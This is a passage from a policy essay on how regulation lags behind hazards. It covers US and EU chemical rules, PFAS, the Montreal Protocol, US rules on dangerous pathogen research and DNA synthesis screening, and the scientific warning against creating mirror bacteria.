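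The rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and set strict exposure limits for the others, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The judges held that EPA must assess the risk of each use separately. They also found too little evidence for its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. If other courts agree, specialists will have to assess one use at a time, which is more work than calculated above. However, the agency's own change of position may have contributed to the result. At the 2025 hearing, judges asked about policies that EPA had chosen not to defend, according to *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

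Other rules are being weakened or reopened. EPA told a court in March 2026 that it would revise its rule on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and finish the new version in 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer*, 2026). In July it delayed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals (Borst, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, 2026). The number of completed evaluations therefore overstates how much protection people have.

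### Making producers supply the evidence

The European Union's REACH law, in force since 2007, puts more of the burden on companies. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties. Larger quantities require more tests. A company that doesn't register a substance can't sell it. The requirement covers old substances as well as new ones. The last deadline for registering old substances was in 2018, and companies have registered more than 20,000 substances in total.

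Under REACH, the capacity to collect data grows with the market, because whoever sells a substance pays for its file. But a German government review in 2018 found that about a third of the files it checked for the highest-volume substances fell short of the legal requirements. Officials must still read the files, decide which risks matter and negotiate restrictions, which can take many years. The EU's list of "substances of very high concern" had only about 250 entries in late 2025. In Parson's terms, REACH has improved the knowledge conditions much more than the control conditions.

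### Replacing one harmful chemical with another

A rule against one substance encourages manufacturers to look for a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. A chemically similar substance often does the same job with the same equipment, but it may also cause the same kind of harm. Regulators call this *regrettable substitution*. Some makers of paint stripper replaced methylene chloride with N-methylpyrrolidone, or NMP, which can harm a developing fetus. EPA proposed restricting both in January 2017, according to a court brief from the Vermont Attorney General's Office, but its 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers covered only methylene chloride.

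The best-known case is PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". Under pressure from regulators, companies phased out one PFAS, PFOA, which studies link to kidney cancer and weaker responses to vaccines. One replacement was GenX, another PFAS, and the EPA concluded in 2021 that it damages the liver in animals.

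Testing every PFAS individually would be impractical. A 2022 GAO report found that available methods could detect and measure only about 50 of the thousands of PFAS, according to an article in the National Law Review. In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed that the EU restrict the whole family, more than 10,000 substances. The European Chemicals Agency planned to finish its scientific opinions in 2026, after which the European Commission and member governments must agree on a law. Minnesota has moved faster, banning intentionally added PFAS in eleven kinds of product from January 2025. Its ban will cover all products from 2032, except where the use is unavoidable. Australia's regulator has completed a draft evaluation of the use and introduction of PFAS, Bergeson reported in October (*Australia Begins Public Consultation on Draft Evaluation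 Statement*, 2026).

US federal action on PFAS remains piecemeal. In February 2026, EPA added one PFAS to the list of chemicals whose releases companies must report (EPA, 2026). In August, an appeals court upheld EPA's decision to classify two PFAS as hazardous substances, which lets the agency make polluters pay for cleanup (Borst, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule*). EPA had planned in 2021 to sort PFAS into categories and test representatives of each, but the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in its review of 2025, called the status of that strategy unclear.

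Industry groups object that PFAS have little in common except their persistence. The family includes inert plastics, refrigerant gases and some medicines, and chipmaking depends on several PFAS. Supporters of a group ban reply that persistence is reason enough, because a substance that never breaks down keeps accumulating and nobody can retrieve it if it later proves toxic. This is a good argument for starting with the family as a whole. Regulators must still decide which uses to exempt, case by case, using evidence about the alternatives to each, but a new PFAS would start out restricted. Rules for pathogen research have similarly moved from listed microbes to kinds of experiment.

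### Does production outpace assessment?

In 2022 Linn Persson, Bethanie Carney Almroth and colleagues applied the backlog argument to the whole world, in the paper to which Kunnas and Jahnke replied. They addressed synthetic chemicals, plastics and other "novel entities", the subject of one of nine *planetary boundaries* that environmental scientists have proposed as limits to safe human pressure on the Earth. Nobody had worked out how much of these materials the planet could tolerate, so they considered several indicators, including production volume, the share of substances with safety data, and the effects of plastic pollution. World chemical production had grown fiftyfold since 1950, and national inventories together listed about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures. Persson and colleagues concluded that production and releases were growing faster than the world's ability to assess and monitor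 them, and that humanity had therefore crossed the boundary.

As Kunnas objected, the conclusion doesn't follow from the backlog alone. Many of the substances still awaiting assessment are probably harmless in normal use. Specialists have studied asbestos for over a century, yet the World Health Organization estimates that exposure to it at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year. Tonnage is also a poor guide to harm, since a small amount of one substance can do more damage than a large amount of another.

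But regulators can't dismiss the backlog, because nobody knows which unexamined substances resemble asbestos. Not knowing a substance's hazards is most dangerous when the substance is long-lasting and widespread, because people could not undo the damage after discovering it. Those properties are often cheaper to estimate than toxicity, so regulators can use them to decide which substances to examine first.

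Carney Almroth proposed a fixed cap on the production and release of chemicals. The cap, which is similar to Tanny's slower assembly line, would reduce exposure to hazards nobody has identified. But it would also restrict harmless substances, and a highly toxic chemical made in small amounts could easily fit under it.

### A specialised treaty that could adapt

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded without limiting chemical production in general. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, thirteen years after the warning and two years after British scientists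 reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The first version was weak. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their use of three halons, a related group used in fire extinguishers. But its drafters had provided ways to strengthen it:

- Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence and the available substitutes at least every four years.
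- Members can tighten the timetable for a listed substance by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds every member without a new round of ratification.
- Members can add new substances through amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them.

In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer to comply and received money from a dedicated fund. The treaty now covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, and countries have phased out about 99% of the use of these substances. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Scientists also detected a serious violation through monitoring.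 In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Regrettable substitution happened here too. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs as well, although climate change lay outside the treaty's original purpose. Extending the treaty to a second hazard supports McDougall's argument that people learn useful methods from particular cases.

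The ozone negotiators had an easier task than EPA. They dealt with a small family of chemicals, few producers and one well-understood kind of damage, so scientists could score each substance by how much ozone it destroyed. The treaty addressed one type of harm, whereas a TSCA evaluation starts with a substance and looks for every harm it might do. Regulators can't organise all chemicals by type of harm, because nobody has a list of every harm to look for.

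The treaty also could not help before anyone had identified the danger. Companies had sold CFCs for more than forty years by 1974, which is why Parson placed ozone damage among the harder types of risk. Paul Crutzen, who later helped discover the smoke effect behind nuclear winter, pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture how much luck had helped. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds for the same uses, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

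## Research on dangerous pathogens: from lists of agents to kinds of experiment

The Asilomar rules covered accidents with one new technique and left deliberate misuse aside. After 2001, American officials had to worry about accidents and attacks, and about microbes already known to be dangerous. They began with a list of organisms and moved over 25 years towards rules about what an experiment might produce. Most of the changes followed a public shock.

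### A list of agents after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people. In June 2002 Congress required every laboratory that held certain microbes or toxins to register and secure them, and ordered background checks on everyone with access. An earlier rule had covered only transfers between laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture maintain the list of these "select agents", which has about sixty entries, including anthrax, Ebola and plague.

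The law applies to private companies as well as universities, and violators can go to prison. It is also fairly easy to enforce because an inspector can compare the contents of a freezer with the list. But an organism stays outside the law until officials add it. The SARS virus killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and then escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, but officials did not list it until 2012. The law also restricts who may hold a microbe much more than what they may do with it. The FBI eventually concluded that an army scientist with authorised access had sent the anthrax letters.

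### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a virus that would make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. No list of human pathogens would have included mousepox, which doesn't infect people, though some related viruses do. The next year, researchers in New York State built poliovirus from purchased DNA, so locking up existing stocks of a virus no longer guaranteed that nobody else could obtain it.

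The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, asked a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider the problem. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, whatever the organism. These closely resemble the seven outcomes that the government decided in July 2026 to stop funding.

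| Experiments to review (National Academies, 2004) | Outcomes the government will not fund (2026) |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Making a pathogen resist useful drugs | Making an agent resist prevention or treatment, or evade detection |
| Helping a pathogen evade detection | Covered by the outcome above |
| Making a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
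| Making a pathogen spread more easily | Making an agent more stable or easier to spread |
| Changing which species a pathogen infects | Changing which species or tissues an agent infects |
| Making an agent usable as a weapon | No direct equivalent |
| No equivalent | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The descriptions have therefore changed little in 22 years. Officials and scientists have argued mainly about which organisms the descriptions should apply to, and whether a project that fits one should be reviewed or banned.

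Fink's committee wanted NIH to extend its review system for recombinant DNA. The government did not do this, but it adopted the committee's proposal for an advisory board. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created in 2004, combined microbiologists and physicians with lawyers and security specialists. It could advise on policy and, if officials asked, give an opinion on a scientific paper, but it could not stop an experiment or a publication.

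### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each reported making H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. NIH had helped pay for both projects. The public argument over whether anyone should do such work began only when the papers were ready for publication.

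That December the advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. Flu researchers announced a 60-day halt in January 2012, later extended to a year. A World Health Organization meeting then favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the complete papers only with people who needed them. In March the board read revised versions and now supported publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers were in print by June.

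Supporters of the experiments argued that knowing which changes let a virus spread would help countries monitor wild strains and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that safer work could provide the same knowledge, and that one escape could kill millions. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

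These estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby extrapolated from recorded infections in high-containment laboratories, whereas Fouchier multiplied the effects of his own laboratory's precautions. His method gives a tiny number if every safeguard fails independently, but carelessness or bad management at an institution can make several fail at once. The recorded infections are a better guide to laboratories in general, though they may exaggerate the danger in the best ones.

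The government issued its first dual-use research policy on 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal. Federal agencies had to review projects that might produce one of seven effects, but only if they involved one of fifteen listed agents. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two further documents from February 2013, after the researchers had ended their halt. One required special approval before the health department could fund experiments like Fouchier's. The control lag was about nine years, counting from the National Academies report.

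### A three-year pause and three reviews

Accidents at federal laboratories, disclosed in the summer of 2014, led the White House to pause funding that October for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS (another coronavirus) more harmful or easier to spread. The CDC reported that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax by mistake, and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. A worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved the disputed kind of experiment, but they made it harder to believe that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

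The pause lasted 38 months, compared with seven for the one before Asilomar. It ended in December 2017 with a new framework for deciding which projects the health department would fund. Klotz and Koblentz, members of a scientists' group at an arms control organisation, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process needed strengthening.

Under the framework, a funding agency such as NIH referred a proposal to a departmental panel if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly virulent. Research for vaccines and disease surveillance was largely exempt. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects, perhaps because very few scientists wanted to do dangerous work, or perhaps because the agencies referred too little of it.

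Some evidence suggests that the filter was too narrow. NIH staff had decided that a grant supporting experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not need review, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. By that reasoning, a virus was excluded from review until someone had demonstrated the ability that made it worth reviewing. This does not show that the experiments caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is still in dispute. The viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes the disease, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

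The pandemic revealed a second gap. COVID-19 kills a small fraction of the people it infects, so a similar virus might not have counted as highly virulent. The advisory board proposed also reviewing work on pathogens with low fatality rates, in a draft described by Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The board had begun discussing reforms in January 2020 but, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), put them on hold so that members could work on the pandemic.

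### Two replacements in two years

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024 that combined the earlier rules, lengthened the list of agents, and added a separate category for any pathogen that researchers might make more capable of causing a pandemic. The policy avoided the usual term "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called somewhat vague. In an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not receive details of risky projects.

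The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which revived the older term and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In June NIH announced that it would end such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest, according to a notice that the University of Maine forwarded to its researchers. NIH suspended 40 projects. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

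The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that meets two conditions. The first is that the research aims at, achieves, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table. The second is that it could cause serious harm to society, such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that disrupts trade in farm products. If a project might meet these conditions, an agency may fund it only after a single government-wide board has reviewed it and the researchers have changed the plan to avoid the banned outcomes.

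The board's members must cover fields from microbiology and medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The board only makes recommendations, but each year it may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless. The audits address a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the panel saw only the projects that funding agencies chose to refer. Scientists must stop work and report within 24 hours if an experiment turns out to be the banned kind. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for violations.

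The policy replaced the 2024 rules, but much of the new system is still unfinished in December 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed NIH's requirements as pending in the second half of that month. The projects NIH flagged in 2025 remain suspended until it issues those requirements. The select agent law still applies. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency has also drafted a biosafety policy that would replace its recombinant DNA guidelines and cover a wider range of hazardous research.

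### Why outcomes are harder to apply than lists

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. A rule based on consequences can cover organisms that nobody had imagined when officials wrote it. The 2026 policy also covers mirror organisms, which do not exist yet. But such a rule is harder to apply than a list, because scientists must predict the result of an experiment. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers often can't predict the result, which is why they do the experiment.

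The wording also covers much ordinary research. Scientists who adapt a human virus to mice to test a treatment have changed which species it infects. Those who study how bacteria become resistant to a drug may produce resistant bacteria. The second condition, serious harm to society, is meant to exclude such cases, but reasonable reviewers will also disagree about when it is met.

Even accurate screening would flag many harmless projects, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 20 projects out of 10,000 are dangerous, and that universities flag 95% of these and 2% of the rest. They would send the board 19 dangerous projects and about 200 harmless ones, and miss one dangerous project. If universities fear losing five years of funding, they will flag more projects. The policy asks the board to finish each review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so a large caseload could hold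 up useful work for much longer than that.

The suspensions of 2025 suggest this concern is realistic. About half of the 40 projects studied tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from the journal *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually regard it as a source of explosive outbreaks. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. To fall under the 2025 order, research also had to pose a risk of significant harm to society, but NIH stopped these projects anyway.

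Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter control for more than a decade, thought officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall suspected that the government meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Experts interviewed for Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

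The government replies that it has replaced several complicated and subjective policies with one clear standard. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not ban the development of medical countermeasures. Agencies can also request a 30-day review in an emergency. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, argued that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own work.

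Bhattacharya's point is strong because the earlier panel reviewed only three projects. The claim that the policy is clear is weaker, since even supporters of regulation could not tell how officials would apply it. A published list of exempt kinds of work, like NIH's 1981 exemption for most experiments with E. coli K-12, would let most scientists skip the review, while the broad definition would still cover anything new.

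### Work without federal money

The 2026 policy enforces its ban by withholding federal funding, so it does not forbid privately funded work of the same kind. Institutions that take federal life-science grants must report such work to the government. The government only encourages institutions without these grants to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

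A Boston University project fell into this gap in 2022. Researchers there combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, and NIH officials learned of the experiments from the resulting publicity. The university said it had paid for the work itself and so did not need NIH's permission. However, the city's health commission had approved the experiments under the kind of local rule that Boston and its neighbours introduced after the recombinant DNA dispute.

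In the United States, the select agent law applies to nearly every laboratory but covers only about sixty agents. The 2026 policy covers work with any microbe, but only at institutions that want federal money. Canada's rules are broad in both respects. Since 2015 they have required a licence for work with all but the least dangerous human pathogens, whoever pays for it.

### DNA orders and AI-designed proteins

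People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence need DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and look into suspicious customers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to the poliovirus experiment of 2002. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily.

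The first binding federal rule was a framework that the White House published in 2024. Starting in April 2025, it required researchers to buy from companies that screen as a condition of federal funding. The control lag, counted from the poliovirus experiment, was almost 23 years, longer than the 19 years it took to constrain the nuclear powers. Epstein and colleagues call the history a series of "reactive steps". Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, described American biosecurity as a whole more favorably, telling the Senate that oversight had evolved as new threats emerged. Both descriptions fit the record, because rules that respond to each threat arrive after it.

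Screening also had a weakness that neither biosecurity officials nor AI developers were likely to find alone. Proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), Wittmann and colleagues showed in 2025 that freely available AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software did not recognise. They worked with four DNA companies to develop and install patches, which improved detection but did not make it complete. They also arranged for an independent organisation to vet anyone who asked for the sensitive details. Officials had failed to set up this kind of restricted sharing for the bird flu papers.

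Biosecurity specialists were aware of the risk from software, which the advisory board had discussed by 2022. But finding this flaw took people who understood both protein design and screening, and the companies that ran the software were needed to fix it. The 2026 research policy leaves purely computational work mostly unrestricted. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. The group has the breadth to notice such hazards, but the policy gives it no power to forbid anything.

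The flaw also shows the trouble with lists, because the software looked for similarity to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper published in May 2026, proposes screening for what a sequence can do, beginning with toxins because their functions are the simplest to model. That would cover unfamiliar designs, but predicting a protein's function is harder than matching its sequence. Scientists face the same trade-off under the new research policy.

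On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 screening framework, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers the new rules a clear improvement:

- Federal grant holders must buy DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that sets technical standards, will test the screening software and try to defeat it. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for themselves.
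- DNA-making machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised.

The requirements take full effect in October 2027. Like the research policy, they leave a gap for private money, because a buyer who uses it may still order from a supplier that does not screen. Companies that screen then bear costs that their competitors avoid. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would require every company selling to American customers to screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress had not passed such a requirement by early December.

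### A treaty with no scientific panel

The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose, so it needs neither lists nor predictions. Members may not develop or keep any microbe or toxin, whatever its origin, in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore already covers a pathogen that someone invents tomorrow. But purpose is hard to establish from outside, since a laboratory that makes vaccines may hold the same organisms as one that makes weapons, and the convention has no inspectors.

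The convention also has no standing body to review new science. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a scientific advisory board since 1998, and the Montreal Protocol has expert panels. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention rely mostly on diplomats' meetings and a support office with a handful of staff. In December 2022 they set up a working group to design, among other things, a permanent mechanism for reviewing scientific developments. The group needed consensus and hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but its members could not agree. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

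## Mirror bacteria: a warning issued before the hazard exists

The warning about mirror bacteria came before anything had gone wrong, unlike most American rules on pathogen research. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to build mirror bacteria, asked that nobody do so. No one had yet made them, and the scientists thought no one could for at least a decade.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

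Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Living things almost always use only one form. Their DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids that make up their proteins are left-handed. Handedness matters because the molecules in a body work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared a mismatch to trying to fit a left glove on a right hand.

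A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the mirror-image forms of life's molecules. On its own it would live and divide like an ordinary bacterium. Evolution works in small steps and cannot flip every molecule in existing life at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

Immune cells detect microbes with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness, so they might miss mirror bacteria. In experiments, the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins and often fails to make antibodies against them. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, and much the same could happen in animals and plants. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that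 eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, so they could spread like an invasive species. Only a few existing antibiotics would work, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and nobody could treat every affected species.

Some defences do not depend on handedness. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025) lists several that should still work against mirror life, though perhaps more slowly, including some antibodies and the reactive forms of oxygen that immune cells release. Scientists disagree about whether these would be enough.

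### A danger spread across several fields

After researchers made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University wrote to *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", according to Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a later workshop. Hardly anyone followed this up, because mirror organisms seemed impossibly far off.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how little attention the danger received in 2019. That February, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria, which might produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, who builds simplified cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers that everybody at the meeting liked the idea. No immunologist or infectious disease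 specialist attended. Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. Chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules and biologists were learning to build cells from parts, but neither group knew how far the other had got.

The scrutiny began with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making charity influenced by effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, which had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried and took the argument for concern to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, in February 2022, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman then consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, also hoping they would find one. None could dismiss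 the danger, and Relman told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person".

Starting in late 2023, a larger group tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. When he looked more closely, he saw that the body might fail at an earlier step and never detect the infection. Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant to explore mirror life, was embarrassed that she had not raised the danger herself. Glass felt ill at the thought that much of the previous twenty years' work could be leading to a catastrophe.

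### What the 38 authors asked for

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. The group had expertise in synthetic biology, ecology, evolution, biosecurity, the search for life on other planets, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Most of them had begun as sceptics. They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, but could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

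They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say publicly that they will not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the relevant building blocks. They proposed no new limits on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, or on most work with synthetic cells.

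Adamala and colleagues asked for a ban on making mirror bacteria at all. The biologists of 1974 had paused their experiments until they could agree on precautions, and the use of weakened organisms made agreement possible at Asilomar. Adamala and colleagues rejected that compromise because a mirror bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory might evolve or escape through human error, and once it existed, someone else could remove the safeguards.

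### Many statements and one binding rule

The warning led to two years of meetings. Some of the people who wrote it helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity led by James Smith. Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation help pay for it. The fund organised conferences for 2025 and 2026 at institutions in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in September 2025.

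Several organisations then took positions:

- The Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.
- UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.
- The World Health Organization stated in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few benefits, but that mirror molecules were "not a focus of concern".
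- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief in March 2026. It rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, as UNU, the United Nations University, summarises it.

None of these statements binds a laboratory. The legal scholar Alta Charo pointed out at the National Academies workshop that nobody could enforce UNESCO's moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it doesn't forbid making one for basic research.

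The one binding rule is the American research policy of July 2026, which covers mirror organisms but applies only to institutions that take federal money. It came 19 months after the warning in *Science*, the same interval as between the first recombinant DNA letter and NIH's interim rules. However, the Purdue chemists had also given reasoning that other scientists could check, and the control lag is about 34 years if counted from their letter. The delay did no known harm, because nobody could have built the organism, but governments spent part of that time funding work towards it.

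Wider rules would need laws and treaties. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged the United States to start on both immediately because each takes years. They also called for a clear American commitment never to develop mirror life, even if the government suspects that others are trying to.

### How far away, and how dangerous?

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, has published the most detailed dissent. Zhu (2025) argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been working on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and is still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different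 components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts.

Other estimates vary widely. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives ten to thirty years and a cost of about half a billion dollars, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives ten to fifty years. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), one expert dismissed the threat because nobody has come close to making such an organism. But Adamala and colleagues also thought it would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances. They disagree with Zhu mainly about how early to act. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

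Doubts about the danger itself are more relevant to whether to ban anything. Critics note that some sugars on the surface of cells, even in pathogens, already occur in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger response than the isolated mirror proteins that researchers have tested. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that mirror bacteria might also struggle to find food, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that the threat ranked at about "position 382" on a list of possible harms to humanity.

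Esvelt overstates the case in replying that no critic has seriously challenged the central hypothesis and that most of the remaining uncertainty is about which mirror bacterium would be worst. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that some speakers thought important evidence was missing on both immunity and survival in the wild. Both sides favour exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which would safely fill some of these gaps. But researchers can't settle the question completely without making the organism, so any decision has to rest on incomplete evidence.

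If the critics are right and governments ban mirror bacteria anyway, science loses an organism with few known uses, but if they are wrong and someone builds one, the damage could be permanent. That difference is a strong argument for banning the organism itself, even if the danger is fairly unlikely. The argument for banning earlier steps is weaker, because science would lose more.

### Where to draw the line

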